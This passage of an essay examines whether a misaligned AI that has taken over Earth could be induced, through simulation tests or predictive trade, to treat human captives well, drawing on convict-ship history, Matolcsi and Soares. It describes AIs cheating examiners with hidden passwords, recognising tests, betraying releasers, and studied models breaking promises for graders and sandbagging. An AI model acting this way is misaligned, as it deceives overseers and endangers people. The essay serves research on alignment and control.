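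People disagree about whether an AI that cares slightly about preserving Earth would give up even a billionth of its resources to do so. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that someone who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of the grocery budget on apples. An AI that slightly prefers a preserved Earth might likewise choose another galaxy over it every time. Greenblatt answered that the relevant kind of care is a willingness to give up a small share of what one has, however much that is. Most people, for example, would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy.

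Greenblatt later estimated a roughly 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. Some of that care might be for humanity's survival alone, without concern for whether people enjoy their lives, and only care about how people live helps with the conditions they are kept in.

An AI also has little reason to neglect its uploads when neglect saves almost nothing. A contented upload may need no more computing power than a miserable one. If so, an AI that has to run its uploads anyway gains nothing by making them suffer, and the slightest care or the weakest evidence would be enough to make it treat them well. It would still save something by running them slowly, or by storing them and never running them. Forging evidence to hide neglect might also take resources. If a convincing forgery takes 3, the saving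 in the first example falls from 9 to 6.

A generous price can make up for weak evidence, as long as there is some evidence. With a gap of 0.02, a payment of 450 is enough to protect a saving of 9. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for sparing one would need a gap of only about 0.1 if the planet were all the AI gave up. On Greenblatt's figures the AI gives up far more, because the uploads alone would cost a trillionth of four billion galaxies, which is hundreds of millions of stars. Ten planets would not cover that. Greenblatt says the true cost could be lower, but it would have to be enormously lower for Matolcsi's offer to be generous.

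Paying generously is also expensive when the evidence is weak, because the buyer will pay many sellers who have cheated. It may be cheaper to strengthen the evidence, for instance by inspecting some of the captives.

### Convicts shipped to Australia

Between 1787 and 1868, Britain sent about 160,000 convicts to Australia, mostly in hired merchant ships. The government could not see what happened at sea, and it changed the terms of payment several times, so economists often use these voyages to show how much a contract can matter.

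Merchants had previously carried convicts to the American colonies, where they sold the convicts' labour on arrival. Bateson (1959) explains in *The Convict Ships* that this gave them a strong reason to land people in good health. In Australia they had to hand the convicts over to the governor and had nothing to sell. For the Second Fleet of 1790, the government paid £17 7s. 6d. for each convict who went on board. Bateson concludes that "dead convicts were more profitable than the living", because the contractor had to cover food and clothing out of that sum.

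*Contracts and convicts* (Donaldson, 2017) reports that 267 of about 1,000 people died at sea and at least 150 more soon after landing. The contractor was a slave-trading firm that could sell any provisions left over at the end of the voyage. Its contract also imposed heavy fines for escapes, so its captains put troublesome convicts in leg restraints designed for slaves. This is the distortion Holmström and Milgrom described. The government penalised the failure it could easily count, and the convicts suffered pain as a result.

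The earlier First Fleet had lost only a little over 3 per cent of its convicts on the voyage. The government had hired those ships by the month and paid for food separately. The contractor, William Richards, spent more than he had to because he hoped for repeat business, and Donaldson describes him as a humanitarian. Either motive could have led him to keep convicts alive when the payment terms alone did not require it.

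In 1792 the government agreed to pay Richards £17 for each Irish convict embarked and £5 more for each one landed in satisfactory health. On the first three ships under the new incentives, in 1793, one of 322 convicts died. Roberts, in his popular economics account *Incentives Matter*, thinks the captains were as greedy as before but now had a reason to act as if they were compassionate.

The words "in satisfactory health" were important. Of the 499 convicts who boarded the *Neptune*, the worst ship of the Second Fleet, 158 died, 269 were incapacitated on arrival and 72 landed in decent health. A bonus for every living convict would have rewarded the contractor for 341 people, compared with 72 if the bonus had required them to be healthy.

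The £5 bonus was still not a large incentive. The government had allowed sixpence a day to feed each convict on an earlier ship, which comes to £4 for a voyage of 160 days. A contractor who halved the rations would save about £2 a head. Suppose, for illustration, that full rations raised the chance of a healthy landing from 80 to 95 per cent. Halving the rations would then lose the contractor an average of only 15 shillings a head in bonuses (0.15 × £5), less than the £2 saved. The bonus would protect the convicts only if short rations reduced the chance of a healthy landing by much more than this, or if the contractor had other reasons to feed them.

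Later voyages also don't fit the simple explanation. The *Hillsborough* sailed in 1798 under a similar contract, which paid £18 for each convict embarked and £4 10s. 6d. for each one landed, yet it had the second-highest death rate in the history of transportation to Australia. Sturgess (2026), in *John Hunter*, blames typhus, which convicts brought on board from Newgate prison and a prison hulk near Portsmouth. Nobody then knew that lice spread the disease. The captain also kept the men locked below because he feared a mutiny, and more time on deck would probably have saved some of them.

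| Voyages | How the government paid | Convicts who died at sea |
|---|---|---|
| First Fleet, 1787–88 | Monthly hire, with food paid for separately | A little over 3% |
| Second Fleet, 1790 | A flat sum for each convict embarked | About 27% |
| *Boddington* and *Sugar Cane*, 1793 | A sum for each convict embarked and a bonus for each landed in health | Under 1% |
| 1796–1800 | Various terms, often with bonuses for landing convicts | 8.2% |
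| 1801–05 | Various terms, with closer supervision of surgeons | 3.1% |
| After the Napoleonic wars | Mostly a flat rate per ton of the ship's size, with a naval surgeon in charge of the convicts' care | 0.8% |

The last three rates come from Sturgess, who leaves out three ships with exceptionally high mortality. He credits the fall after 1800 mainly to Jeremiah Fitzpatrick, an Irish surgeon and former prison inspector who took charge of inspecting the convict ships in 1795. Fitzpatrick brought back bonuses for surgeons, but he also told them what good care looked like, pressed for better ventilation and water purifiers, and had sick men taken off before departure. From 1798 surgeons had to keep a journal of illnesses and treatments.

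Historians disagree about when the decisive change came. Bateson emphasises the naval surgeons who took charge of the convicts' care from 1814 and answered to the navy rather than to the contractor. In *Convict Transportation to New South Wales, 1787–1849* (2018), Sturgess, Rahman and Argyrous found a larger fall in deaths in 1800, after the government began to supervise ships' surgeons more closely. In *Commissioning Human Services* (2017), Sturgess, Argyrous and Rahman attribute the improvement to the design of the whole system, including monitoring and management. Whichever date is right, bonuses were at most part of the cause.

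Even comparing the First and Second Fleets can't isolate the effect of the contract, because the weather and the passengers' health changed too. John Marshall commanded the *Scarborough* in both fleets, losing one convict out of 208 on the first voyage and 73 out of 259 on the second. In *Convict Transportation in the Age of Abolition, 1787-1807*, Darwin (2016) mainly blames bad weather and illness, and thinks an attorney invented many of the stories of cruelty.

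The government eventually went back to hiring ships by the ton, with no bonus to the contractor for each convict landed, and deaths fell to their lowest level. By then it also supplied the food. Botany Baymen's *Transportation Contracts* (2024), a short history of the agreements, dates that change to 1797. A contractor who doesn't buy the food saves nothing on it when a convict dies, so the change removed much of the saving that the condition describes. Some captains still stole rations, as on the *Atlas* a few years later, and it took a surgeon on board to make sure that people received what the government had sent.

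Unlike these captains, an AI would understand disease, so ignorance would not kill its captives as it killed the men on the *Hillsborough*, and its incentives would matter more. But the government paid mainly for arrivals and health, which officials could check at the dock. A convict could spend months in irons in the dark and still walk ashore healthy enough for the government to pay the bonus.

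When the convicts landed, officials also asked them how they had been treated. Some were probably too frightened to answer, but enough complained to start many inquiries, and the government could withhold money from contractors who had broken their terms. This worked because the captain's power over the convicts ended at the port. Aliens who took delivery of captives could question them too, if the AI had not already altered the captives' memories. A buyer in another branch cannot question them, because the captives never arrive there.

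## Checking the seller by simulating it

A buyer in another branch could still simulate a world like the captives' and watch an AI take it over. The AI and people in that simulation aren't the real seller and captives, so the simulation gives the real seller a reason to behave well only if the seller can't tell whether its own world is simulated.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted a version on the SL4 message board in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions it briefly in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture", in which an AI that suspects it is in a simulation tries to please whoever might be running it. Matolcsi doesn't claim to have invented any of the arguments, and wrote his version in 2024 because he couldn't find a concrete proposal anywhere.

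### The test

In Matolcsi's proposal, a successful civilisation spends a small part of its wealth on simulating many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. Each simulation only has to fool a young AI that is clever enough to take over a planet but can't yet build vastly smarter successors. If no computer simulation is convincing enough, the buyer can use real planets, surround them with false stars, and watch through tiny robots as life evolves and builds its own AI.

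An AI then takes over one of these worlds. To pass the test, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also write the promise to leave them alone into its own code before it makes itself much smarter or investigates whether its world is real. An AI that investigates first fails, because an AI that had proved its world real would have no reason to bind itself.

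If the buyer's advisers find the commitment sound and binding on the AI's successors too, the buyer reveals itself and hands over the ten planets on its price list, on condition that the AI doesn't torture anyone there. If the AI harms people or starts testing its world, the buyer stops it, and the most the AI can expect is a computer to run on. Matolcsi wants the AI to be glad it existed even if it fails, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer doesn't count as a threat, which a clever AI might refuse to give in to.

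The AI that holds the real captives receives no message from the buyer, so it has to work out for itself that such tests probably exist. Matolcsi published his intention to pay for them partly so that an AI might find it and take it as evidence of what people in luckier branches will do. An AI persuaded by this would change its own code so that it could not harm the people on Earth, and could then conquer the rest of the universe. As its empire grew, it would become increasingly sure that nobody would bother to simulate so much, but its code would still prevent it from harming the people on Earth.

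### When complying pays

Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a test. If it complies, it gains ten planets if it is in a test and loses one if it isn't. For an AI that values planets equally, complying pays if

10q > 1 − q,

which means that q must exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the AI simply counts worlds, slightly more than one test for every ten real takeovers is enough.

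The threshold depends only on the ratio of what the buyer offers to what the AI gives up, so the buyer can keep it at 1/11 by offering ten times as much as the AI gives up. This offer may have to be far more than a planet. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay in spreading through space puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If rival aliens are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could lose up to one part in a hundred million. He would find out how much each simulated AI expects to lose and offer significantly more. Ten times the larger figure is one part in ten million of the reachable universe, and he thinks enough people would willingly contribute that much.

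Some AIs might want only to survive and have no use for more planets. Matolcsi would offer such an AI a chance of survival that depends on how it treats people. It would survive for certain if it handed power to a successor that served humans, have a 50 per cent chance if it merely left people safe and free, and have at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

The test can also influence a causal reasoner, because if it is in a test, its good conduct would cause the reward. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AIs that care only about the short term, gives a smaller example with the same stakes. An agent that cares only about its own reward has two buttons. The first gives it 1 point and ends the game, while the second takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent that played the previous round. The first button earns it more points, but it has a selfish reason to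 press the second if the earlier agent may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist.

Several commenters on Matolcsi's proposal thought the simulations were unnecessary, because an AI that weighs all branches together would care about the total number of planets humans give away. A million simulations offering ten planets each would influence it no more than a single simulation offering ten million. Matolcsi agrees about that kind of AI but would still run the million simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason less consistently and be swayed by how likely it is to be in one, and dividing the planets among them takes the buyer almost no extra resources.

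### Guessing which AIs exist

Soares objects that the buyer doesn't know which AIs to simulate. He measures this ignorance in bits, where N bits means 2ᴺ equally likely possibilities. Ten bits, for example, means 1,024 possible AIs. If only one exists, a buyer that simulates one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it. Soares concludes that a real AI should think its odds of being in a simulation fall as 2⁻ᴺ.

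At those odds, complying is worthwhile only if 10 × 2⁻ᴺ is greater than 1. Ten planets are therefore enough only if N is less than about 3.3 bits, meaning the buyer has narrowed the possibilities to fewer than ten. With 30 bits of uncertainty, the payment would have to exceed a billion planets. Running more tests doesn't solve this, because the buyer must pay each AI that passes. A thousand tests improve the odds a thousandfold but also multiply the total payment by up to a thousand.

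Soares thinks N would be very large. He compares the buyer to someone looking at a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. That person could easily invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but hardly any invented arrangement would return to the corner if the physics were run backwards. Similarly, a simulated history could look convincing even though the big bang would almost never lead to it. Humans whose branch split off at the last minute would know exactly which AI to simulate, but he expects almost no such branches to survive.

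Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which AIs exist either. It might notice that its makers have two eyes, or that a man called Sam Altman built it, but it can't tell whether these facts are more likely in a real world than in a simulated one. He imagines that humans succeed in half of all branches and run two tests after each success. There are then two tests for every real takeover, so an AI should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a test, whatever else it notices about its world.

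This reply works completely only if the AI and the buyer are equally ignorant. Suppose the buyer chooses from 1,024 equally plausible AIs, but the AI can tell that only 64 of them could arise in a real world and that it is one of those. The buyer then wastes most of its tests on the other 960, so running one test for every real takeover gives the AI odds of only 1 to 16 that it is in a test, and ten planets aren't enough. Running two tests for every real takeover raises the odds to 1 to 8, and ten planets are just enough. The main uncertainty is therefore how much better the AI is at recognising a real history than the buyer is at inventing one.

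Matolcsi saw no reason why a young AI would be better at this than a civilisation that controls whole galaxies. Soares answered that the AI would look for the simplest explanation of what it sees, and wouldn't need to calculate which histories are real. Soares argued that a world that follows directly from the laws of physics is simpler than the same world inside a computer whose owner picked it from 2ᴺ others. Matolcsi countered that specifying a computer on a distant planet takes no more information than specifying the Earth. At the end of the exchange, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what impartial judges would say, and Soares was happy to accept.

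Matolcsi's argument seems stronger for a young AI, which can't replay the universe from the beginning to find out which histories occur. But the argument depends on the AI staying ignorant of this, and Soares's objection could become decisive as the AI learns more. That gives the buyer another reason to insist that the AI bind itself early.

The two also discussed avoiding the guesswork by secretly watching real aliens build their own AIs. Soares pointed out that the buyer would then not need to hide, because it could visit every AI it met and offer a star for saved copies of the AI's makers. Visiting openly would be simpler if the buyer only wanted survivors, but it would learn more about their welfare by hiding. It could then see how an AI treats people when it thinks it is alone, before it has a reason to improve conditions for a customer.

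### Simulations run by the winner

One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal argued that an AI that has taken over the universe could also run simulations, recreating its own early existence without any human buyer. With enough of these decoys, a young AI would conclude that it was probably either in one of them or in the real world, and could do as it liked. The commenter thought the AI would have a large advantage, because it would win in far more branches than humans would and its decoys could be short and crude.

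Suppose humans win in one branch in a hundred and run 10,000 tests in each branch they win, an average of 100 tests per branch overall. If AIs ran about 10,000 decoys in each branch they won, only around 1 per cent of all the simulations would be tests. A young AI that acted on what seemed most likely would then ignore the tests.

A decoy that gives no reward whatever the young AI does would not sway a young AI that weighs the payoffs, because it gives no reason to choose either way. The young AI would still compare the human tests with the real world, and for every real planet at stake the tests offer 100 prizes of ten planets. To cancel that, the victorious AIs would have to offer young AIs about 1,000 planets in total for not sparing humans, in order to save one planet. Matolcsi makes the same point in general terms when he says that outbidding humanity is what would really take resources.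 Some humans would give up much more than a planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally would never make that trade.

The same commenter thought that what should ultimately matter is how likely humans were to win and how much they would pay. If they win in one branch in a hundred, each surviving civilisation has 99 lost Earths to rescue and must pay more than 99 planets in all, and running more simulations doesn't reduce that total.

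The AI might also worry about other simulators with other wishes. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an April 2025 essay, proposes that simulators reward powerful beings for kindness to weaker ones. In a reply, Matolcsi asked how an AI could know that its judges cared about humans rather than octopuses or rocks. He suggested starting with the most obvious partners, the humans and AIs that won in branches that split off around ChatGPT's release.

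### From the first day to a billion years

The buyer can see everything inside a test, so it can ask for good treatment as easily as for survival. The AI gets paid only if it is in a test and treats people well, so the payment gap equals q. In the earlier example, the payment was 30 and neglect saved 9. If savings inside a simulation are worth nothing to the AI, it does at least as well by treating people well when 30q is at least 9(1 − q), which means q is at least about 23 per cent.

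That calculation applies to one moment, but captives need good treatment for as long as they live. Sparing people on the first day takes few resources, and an AI might do it to give itself time to think. At that point it might put the chance that it is in a test at 50 per cent, but after a thousand years and a million settled stars it might put the chance closer to one in a thousand. The payment would then have to be nearly 9,000 to outweigh a saving of 9. A buyer that rewarded good conduct on the first day, or in the first century, would learn very little about how the real captives live after that.

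Matolcsi's answer is the early commitment, which the AI makes while it still thinks someone may be watching and which removes its freedom to mistreat people. Inside the simulation, the buyer can inspect that commitment closely. It has the AI's entire program, which it can stop, copy and rerun, and its inspectors are much smarter than the AI. They could give a thousand copies different futures, such as a human revolt, an energy shortage or a rival's offer to buy the captives for experiments, and see whether the commitment holds in each.

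It is harder to know what will happen once the AI becomes more capable than it was when it made the promise. Matolcsi concedes that an AI would more or less have to solve the alignment problem to change its own goals reliably. He would give it as much time as it needed, and thinks it would want to solve the problem anyway before building smarter successors.

But an AI that wants paperclips only needs its successors to agree with it about paperclips, while the captives need those successors to keep meaning roughly what people today mean by "harm" and "freedom". A later version of the AI might keep the promise as worded but decide that sedation is harmless, or that people whose bodies have changed over a million years are no longer the humans it promised to protect. The inspectors can look for such loopholes only in the futures they think to simulate, and if the AI eventually becomes as clever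 as they are, it may find others.

The buyer also never inspects the commitment that protects the real captives. It learns only what similar AIs write when they think someone might check. The real AI still has a reason to be careful, because it doesn't know how good the inspectors are. If it deliberately leaves a loophole, it risks losing the reward in worlds where the inspectors find that loophole. This doubt helps the captives while it lasts, and it is no longer needed once the AI has a sound commitment in its code.

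The captives' welfare depends as much on what the AI commits to as on how strong the commitment is. An AI could make an unbreakable commitment that guarantees its human captives only bare survival. If the real AI thinks its judges would accept this, it has no reason to promise more. Matolcsi's terms also include freedom, but they protect real captives only to the extent that their AI guesses that the judges want freedom for them.

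### The people inside the test

An accurate simulation of a takeover includes people, and if they can feel, the test itself creates captives. Some of the simulated AIs will treat them badly, because the buyer would not need the test if every AI could be trusted to treat captives well.

Suppose the scheme raises the share of AIs that treat people well from 20 to 80 per cent. If the buyer runs ten tests for every real Earth, it prevents the mistreatment of 0.6 of a real population per Earth on average, but two simulated populations are mistreated in the tests. A buyer that cared about real and simulated populations equally would have made matters worse. It could do much better by running one test for every ten Earths and offering a hundred times as much in each. The total on offer would be the same, but only 0.02 of a simulated population would be mistreated per real Earth. However, an AI might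 dismiss a large prize that it thinks it is unlikely to receive, so Matolcsi prefers many tests with small prizes.

Matolcsi proposes that the buyer do everything it can to ensure that all the beings it creates are eventually happy to have lived. He prefers to use willing actors or p-zombies (stand-ins that feel nothing). If the AI would notice these substitutes, he would use people who can feel and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly end up grateful.

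Actors are the easiest for the AI to detect, because a powerful AI might scan people's brains and find that an actor knows the world is staged. The buyer could block that memory during the performance, but an actor who has forgotten about acting can suffer as much as anyone else.

P-zombies would work as stand-ins only while nobody on the simulated Earth could tell whether another being has feelings. Matolcsi notes that a person who knows she is conscious has some evidence that she isn't in the kind of test he would prefer, but the AI has no access to that evidence. If the AI ever developed a reliable test for consciousness, it could check its captives, find that they had feelings, and conclude that its world was probably real. A buyer who wants to know whether uploads are suffering needs the same science, and progress in it would make p-zombies harder to use.

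The test stays realistic with an afterlife, because the AI still deals with people who really feel. But the afterlife compensates them only after they have suffered, and Matolcsi admits that some people think some harms can't be compensated. The buyer also puts them through the takeover without their consent, which is hard to reconcile with its reason for paying.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests that if a simulated ruler decides to torture someone, the simulators could replace the victim with an actor just before the torture starts and move the victim to a better life. They might also skip the computations that involve suffering and guess the results, then edit the ruler's beliefs if it notices that something is wrong. This could work for torture, because the decision comes before the pain. Slow neglect is harder to handle, since there may be no moment when the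 AI decides to make people lonely or hopeless. And the more the buyer edits the AI's mind, the less the buyer can infer from its conduct about how an unedited AI would behave in the real world.

Stopping cruelty quickly in a simulation can also help the AI work out when its world is real. In Matolcsi's scheme, the buyer stops the AI as soon as it notices a breach. An AI that expects this can hurt someone and wait. If nobody intervenes, it can conclude that nobody is watching and do what it likes for the next billion years. The risk of losing the reward may deter the first act of cruelty, but once the AI has got away with one, the scheme no longer deters it. The buyer could make this test less informative by sometimes waiting years before it intervenes, but the people in the simulation would suffer during those years.

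Matolcsi discusses a similar leak that concerns the AI itself. He refuses to create an AI that could never be glad to exist. If such an AI arose in the real world, it might reason that a kind simulator would not have made it, conclude that its world was real, and kill everyone. He considers this unlikely and would keep his rule anyway. Simulating only AIs without feelings wouldn't avoid the problem, because a real AI with feelings would then know that it wasn't in a test.

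### Do AI systems act on judges they cannot see?

The scheme assumes that an AI will change its conduct for a judge it has never met. Nobody can test this on an AI that has taken over a planet, but models that companies train today provide some evidence. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated process called the grader scores a model's outputs and the model is rewarded for high scores. A reward-seeker is a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards, even if its developers intended something else.

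An AI that wants reward has no obvious reason to care where the reward comes from. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, an essay from February 2026, asks whether such an AI would therefore respond to offers from outside the company that trains it. A distant party could promise to reward it later for what it does now, or could simulate its situation many times and reward different conduct in the simulations. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also considers AIs that act on rewards they expect future AIs to give them retroactively. It mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's related case of an AI that believes it is in a simulation. Matolcsi's seller would be responding to a distant incentive of this kind.

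These arguments concern what an AI might do, but an experiment by the AI company OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, measured a closely related tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them behave well. A buyer watching a simulated AI be kind to people has the same difficulty.

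The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote sets of false documents in the style of articles and textbooks and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test. They then gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behaviour differed.

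In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without that tool. Researchers gave this task to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the model's belief about the grader had therefore grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

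The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' preferences changed much less during training, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

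The method's results also matched what the researchers already knew about some models' tendencies. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to flatter either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please. Another copy, which Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat for reward, shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A second cheating model, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

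These results are bad news for people who build AI, because a model's honesty may depend on who it thinks is scoring it. But they are partly encouraging for a buyer of good treatment. The late version of o3 kept its promises far more often because of a belief about a judge it never saw, and further training had made it more sensitive to such beliefs. In another example from the study, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and a stray block of data suggested that some grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4, so a hint of an unseen judge was enough to override a plain request.

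But the judge in these experiments was close at hand, and the models had learned from long experience that graders exist. A young AI would have no such experience of simulators who reward it with planets. Matolcsi thinks an AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see for beings it can't, although he guesses that such an AI would be less likely to take over. Implanting the belief might also be hard. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the researchers, cites earlier work showing that models usually retain false facts only if they are plausible. It also describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a test would lead its developers to erase some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that they had already done so, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

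Højmark and colleagues also found models that noticed they were in an experiment. One decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another sided with users because it thought the real graders would reward that. A buyer running simulated takeovers can tolerate an AI that suspects it is in a simulation, as long as it would be equally suspicious in the real world. If the AI is more suspicious in simulations than in the real world, it will behave well in the simulations and the buyer will pay for good treatment that the real captives never receive.

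The study doesn't settle why these models seek a good score. Some may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, and others as a means to something else, such as keeping their goals safe from retraining. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that the results fit both explanations, but that the first probably describes current models better. Matolcsi's paperclip maker is of the second kind, because it would treat people well only if it thought a judge had power over how many paperclips there would be. The researchers propose testing for this second motive by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals, but they have not yet run the experiment.

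## Payment that depends on a prediction of the seller's conduct

A buyer in another branch could also trade with an AI that is certain its world is real. The buyer would predict how the AI treats its captives and hand over planets in its own branch only if it expects good treatment. Nothing from the buyer reaches the AI, so the AI has a reason to behave well only if it thinks the buyer predicts correctly and sees its own choice as linked to that prediction.

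### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle about such choices, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

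If the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes, taking only the closed box earns at least as much on average if

p × 1,000,000 ≥ (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which means that p must be at least 0.5005. At that level she has a 50.05 per cent chance of the million if she leaves the $1,000 and a 49.95 per cent chance if she takes it. The payment gap is 0.001, and 0.001 times the million equals the $1,000 she gives up. A predictor barely better than a coin is good enough because the prize is a thousand times the temptation. With the earlier figures for captives, a payment of 30 and a saving of 9, the gap must be 0.3, so a predictor equally reliable about kind and neglectful sellers must be right 65 per cent of the time.

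In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the AI to leave the $1,000 in a second box. An AI that reasons causally takes both boxes however good the predictor is, because its choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential and functional reasoners take only the closed box. If an evidential reasoner can see the million in the box, however, it takes the $1,000 too, because its choice no longer tells it anything about the contents. A functional reasoner still leaves the $1,000, because the predictor fills the box only for agents that would do so. A buyer who pays in advance with paperclips the AI can count may therefore lose its influence over an evidential reasoner as soon as it pays.

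### What the payment has to depend on

Soares argued in 2022 that, contrary to what some people hope, using one of these less familiar decision theories would not make an AI generous on principle. The AI leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only because doing so makes it richer. If someone fills the closed box no matter what, the same AI takes both boxes. A buyer who pays every seller that keeps people alive is like someone who fills every box.

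Soares's main example is a group of people who have a paperclip-making AI locked in a computer. They offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe. They study its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the bargain. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than what they expect from the next AI, so they let it out. According to Soares, they have already lost, because they would have released any traitor that looked the same to them. The AI would get out even if it planned to betray them, and it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything.

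A buyer can fail in this way even if its predictions are nearly always right. Suppose almost all of one company's AIs treat captives well and almost all of another's neglect them, because the companies train them differently. A buyer who knows only which company made an AI could pay the first company's AIs and rarely make a mistake. But an AI that knows it came from the first company will be paid whatever it does, so its payment gap is zero. Soares makes the same distinction. He says people may well approve of good AIs more often than bad ones, but what matters to a particular AI is whether their decision about it depends on what it will do.

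An honest AI therefore wants the buyer to understand its mind, but a dishonest one has an even stronger reason to seem understandable, since it can collect the payment and also keep what it saves by breaking the deal. The buyer can't rely on any argument or display that a dishonest AI could also produce. Soares thinks this rules out bargaining with AIs like the ones companies build today, which consist of huge masses of numbers nobody can interpret.

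Soares argues that a superintelligence could become confident enough that people had misjudged it to refuse to give up even a single star, roughly one part in 10²⁴ of what it could eventually reach. A generous price can normally make up for weak evidence, so even a slight chance that people had understood the AI might justify giving up so little. A chance of one in 10²⁴ is about as small as that of eighty coin tosses all landing heads, but the AI could find strong evidence that people had misjudged it by scanning their brains and seeing that they never looked at the part of its code that mattered.

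This seems convincing about the AI's makers, who are within its reach. It is less convincing about a civilisation in another branch, because the AI can't scan its buyers there or read their notes, just as they can't inspect its captives. It would have to conclude from theory alone that a civilisation with galaxies of computers could not predict it, and it is hard to see how it could be sure.

### The hidden password

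An AI can treat its trading partners differently. Soares imagines one that adds a few obscure parts to its own mind. They contain a rule to cooperate only with those who understand the AI well enough to read the password "potato" there. A human examiner can make sense of everything except the obscure parts, and gives the AI the benefit of the doubt. An alien superintelligence reads those parts and says "potato", so the AI keeps its promise to the alien but betrays the human.

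The aliens might refuse to deal with a mind that cheats others. Soares doubts that many would refuse on principle, or that trade with them would be worth as much as the half of the universe the AI gains by cheating. He is less sure how much the AI would benefit from making its thinking obscure, because each obscure part also deters some partners who could otherwise just manage to follow it.

An AI that sells captives could use the same trick to treat them well for buyers who can predict its conduct and merely keep them alive for the rest. Suppose two civilisations each offer 30 for a population of uploads, and good treatment again costs 9 more than neglect. The first predicts the AI's conduct well, so its payment gap is 0.9, while the second's is only 0.02. If the AI runs a separate set of copies for each buyer, good treatment raises its average income by 27 from the first and by 0.6 from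 the second. Only the first gain exceeds the extra cost of 9, so the AI treats the first set well and neglects the second.

If both buyers are paying for the same people, good treatment raises the AI's income by 27.6 and costs it 9, so the perceptive buyer protects everyone. This applies to living people on a single Earth, but it applies to uploads only if the contract covers every copy. A less perceptive buyer has the most to gain from that term and is the least able to enforce it. It also may not know that its perception is poor, because it can't distinguish a password it has missed from the absence of one. It could refuse any seller whose mind it can't read completely, but it would then turn away honest sellers whose minds are complicated.

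### Could the buyer have built something better?

Soares claims that anyone who could verify a bargain could build a benevolent AI instead, and he says the same about specifying one. To trust a paperclip maker, people would have to find the promise in its mind and make sure no other part would later override it. With that skill, they could even keep the paperclip maker switched off until it wrote the code for a new AI that would demonstrably use 99.9 per cent of the universe for human purposes and 0.1 per cent for paperclips. If they could verify that code, they would have no reason to offer the paperclip maker half the universe.

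*Honorable AI*, an essay about making a deal with an AI that keeps its promises, relies on a possible exception. The AI's makers would tell it that humanity seems about to lose control of the world, and would let it act if it promised to destroy all attempts at rival AIs for 1,000 years while affecting human life as little as possible, and then to leave with half of the universe. The AI needs to be honourable but doesn't need to want what humans want. Honour might be easier to find or recognise than benevolence, just as people can trust a banker who doesn't love them. But the kind of honour people know may depend on human limits, such as being bad at working out when a lie would succeed. Nobody has shown that it would survive in a mind that became far more intelligent.

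Soares's claim is strongest for people on Earth deciding whether to release their first powerful AI. Even if the claim is true, a superintelligent buyer elsewhere can still have reason to trade. That buyer may have built a benevolent AI long ago, but it can't send that AI to the branch where the captives are. The seller already controls the captives' world, so the buyer can only pay the seller or do nothing.

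The main difficulty, more than the buyer's skill, is that a buyer in another branch has to work out which AI exists there before it can read the AI's code. Soares raises this problem in his objection to simulating the seller. The AI's makers in Soares's discussion at least have its code already. The seller may also be as intelligent as the buyer, or become so later, which would make it harder to predict.

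### Programs that read each other

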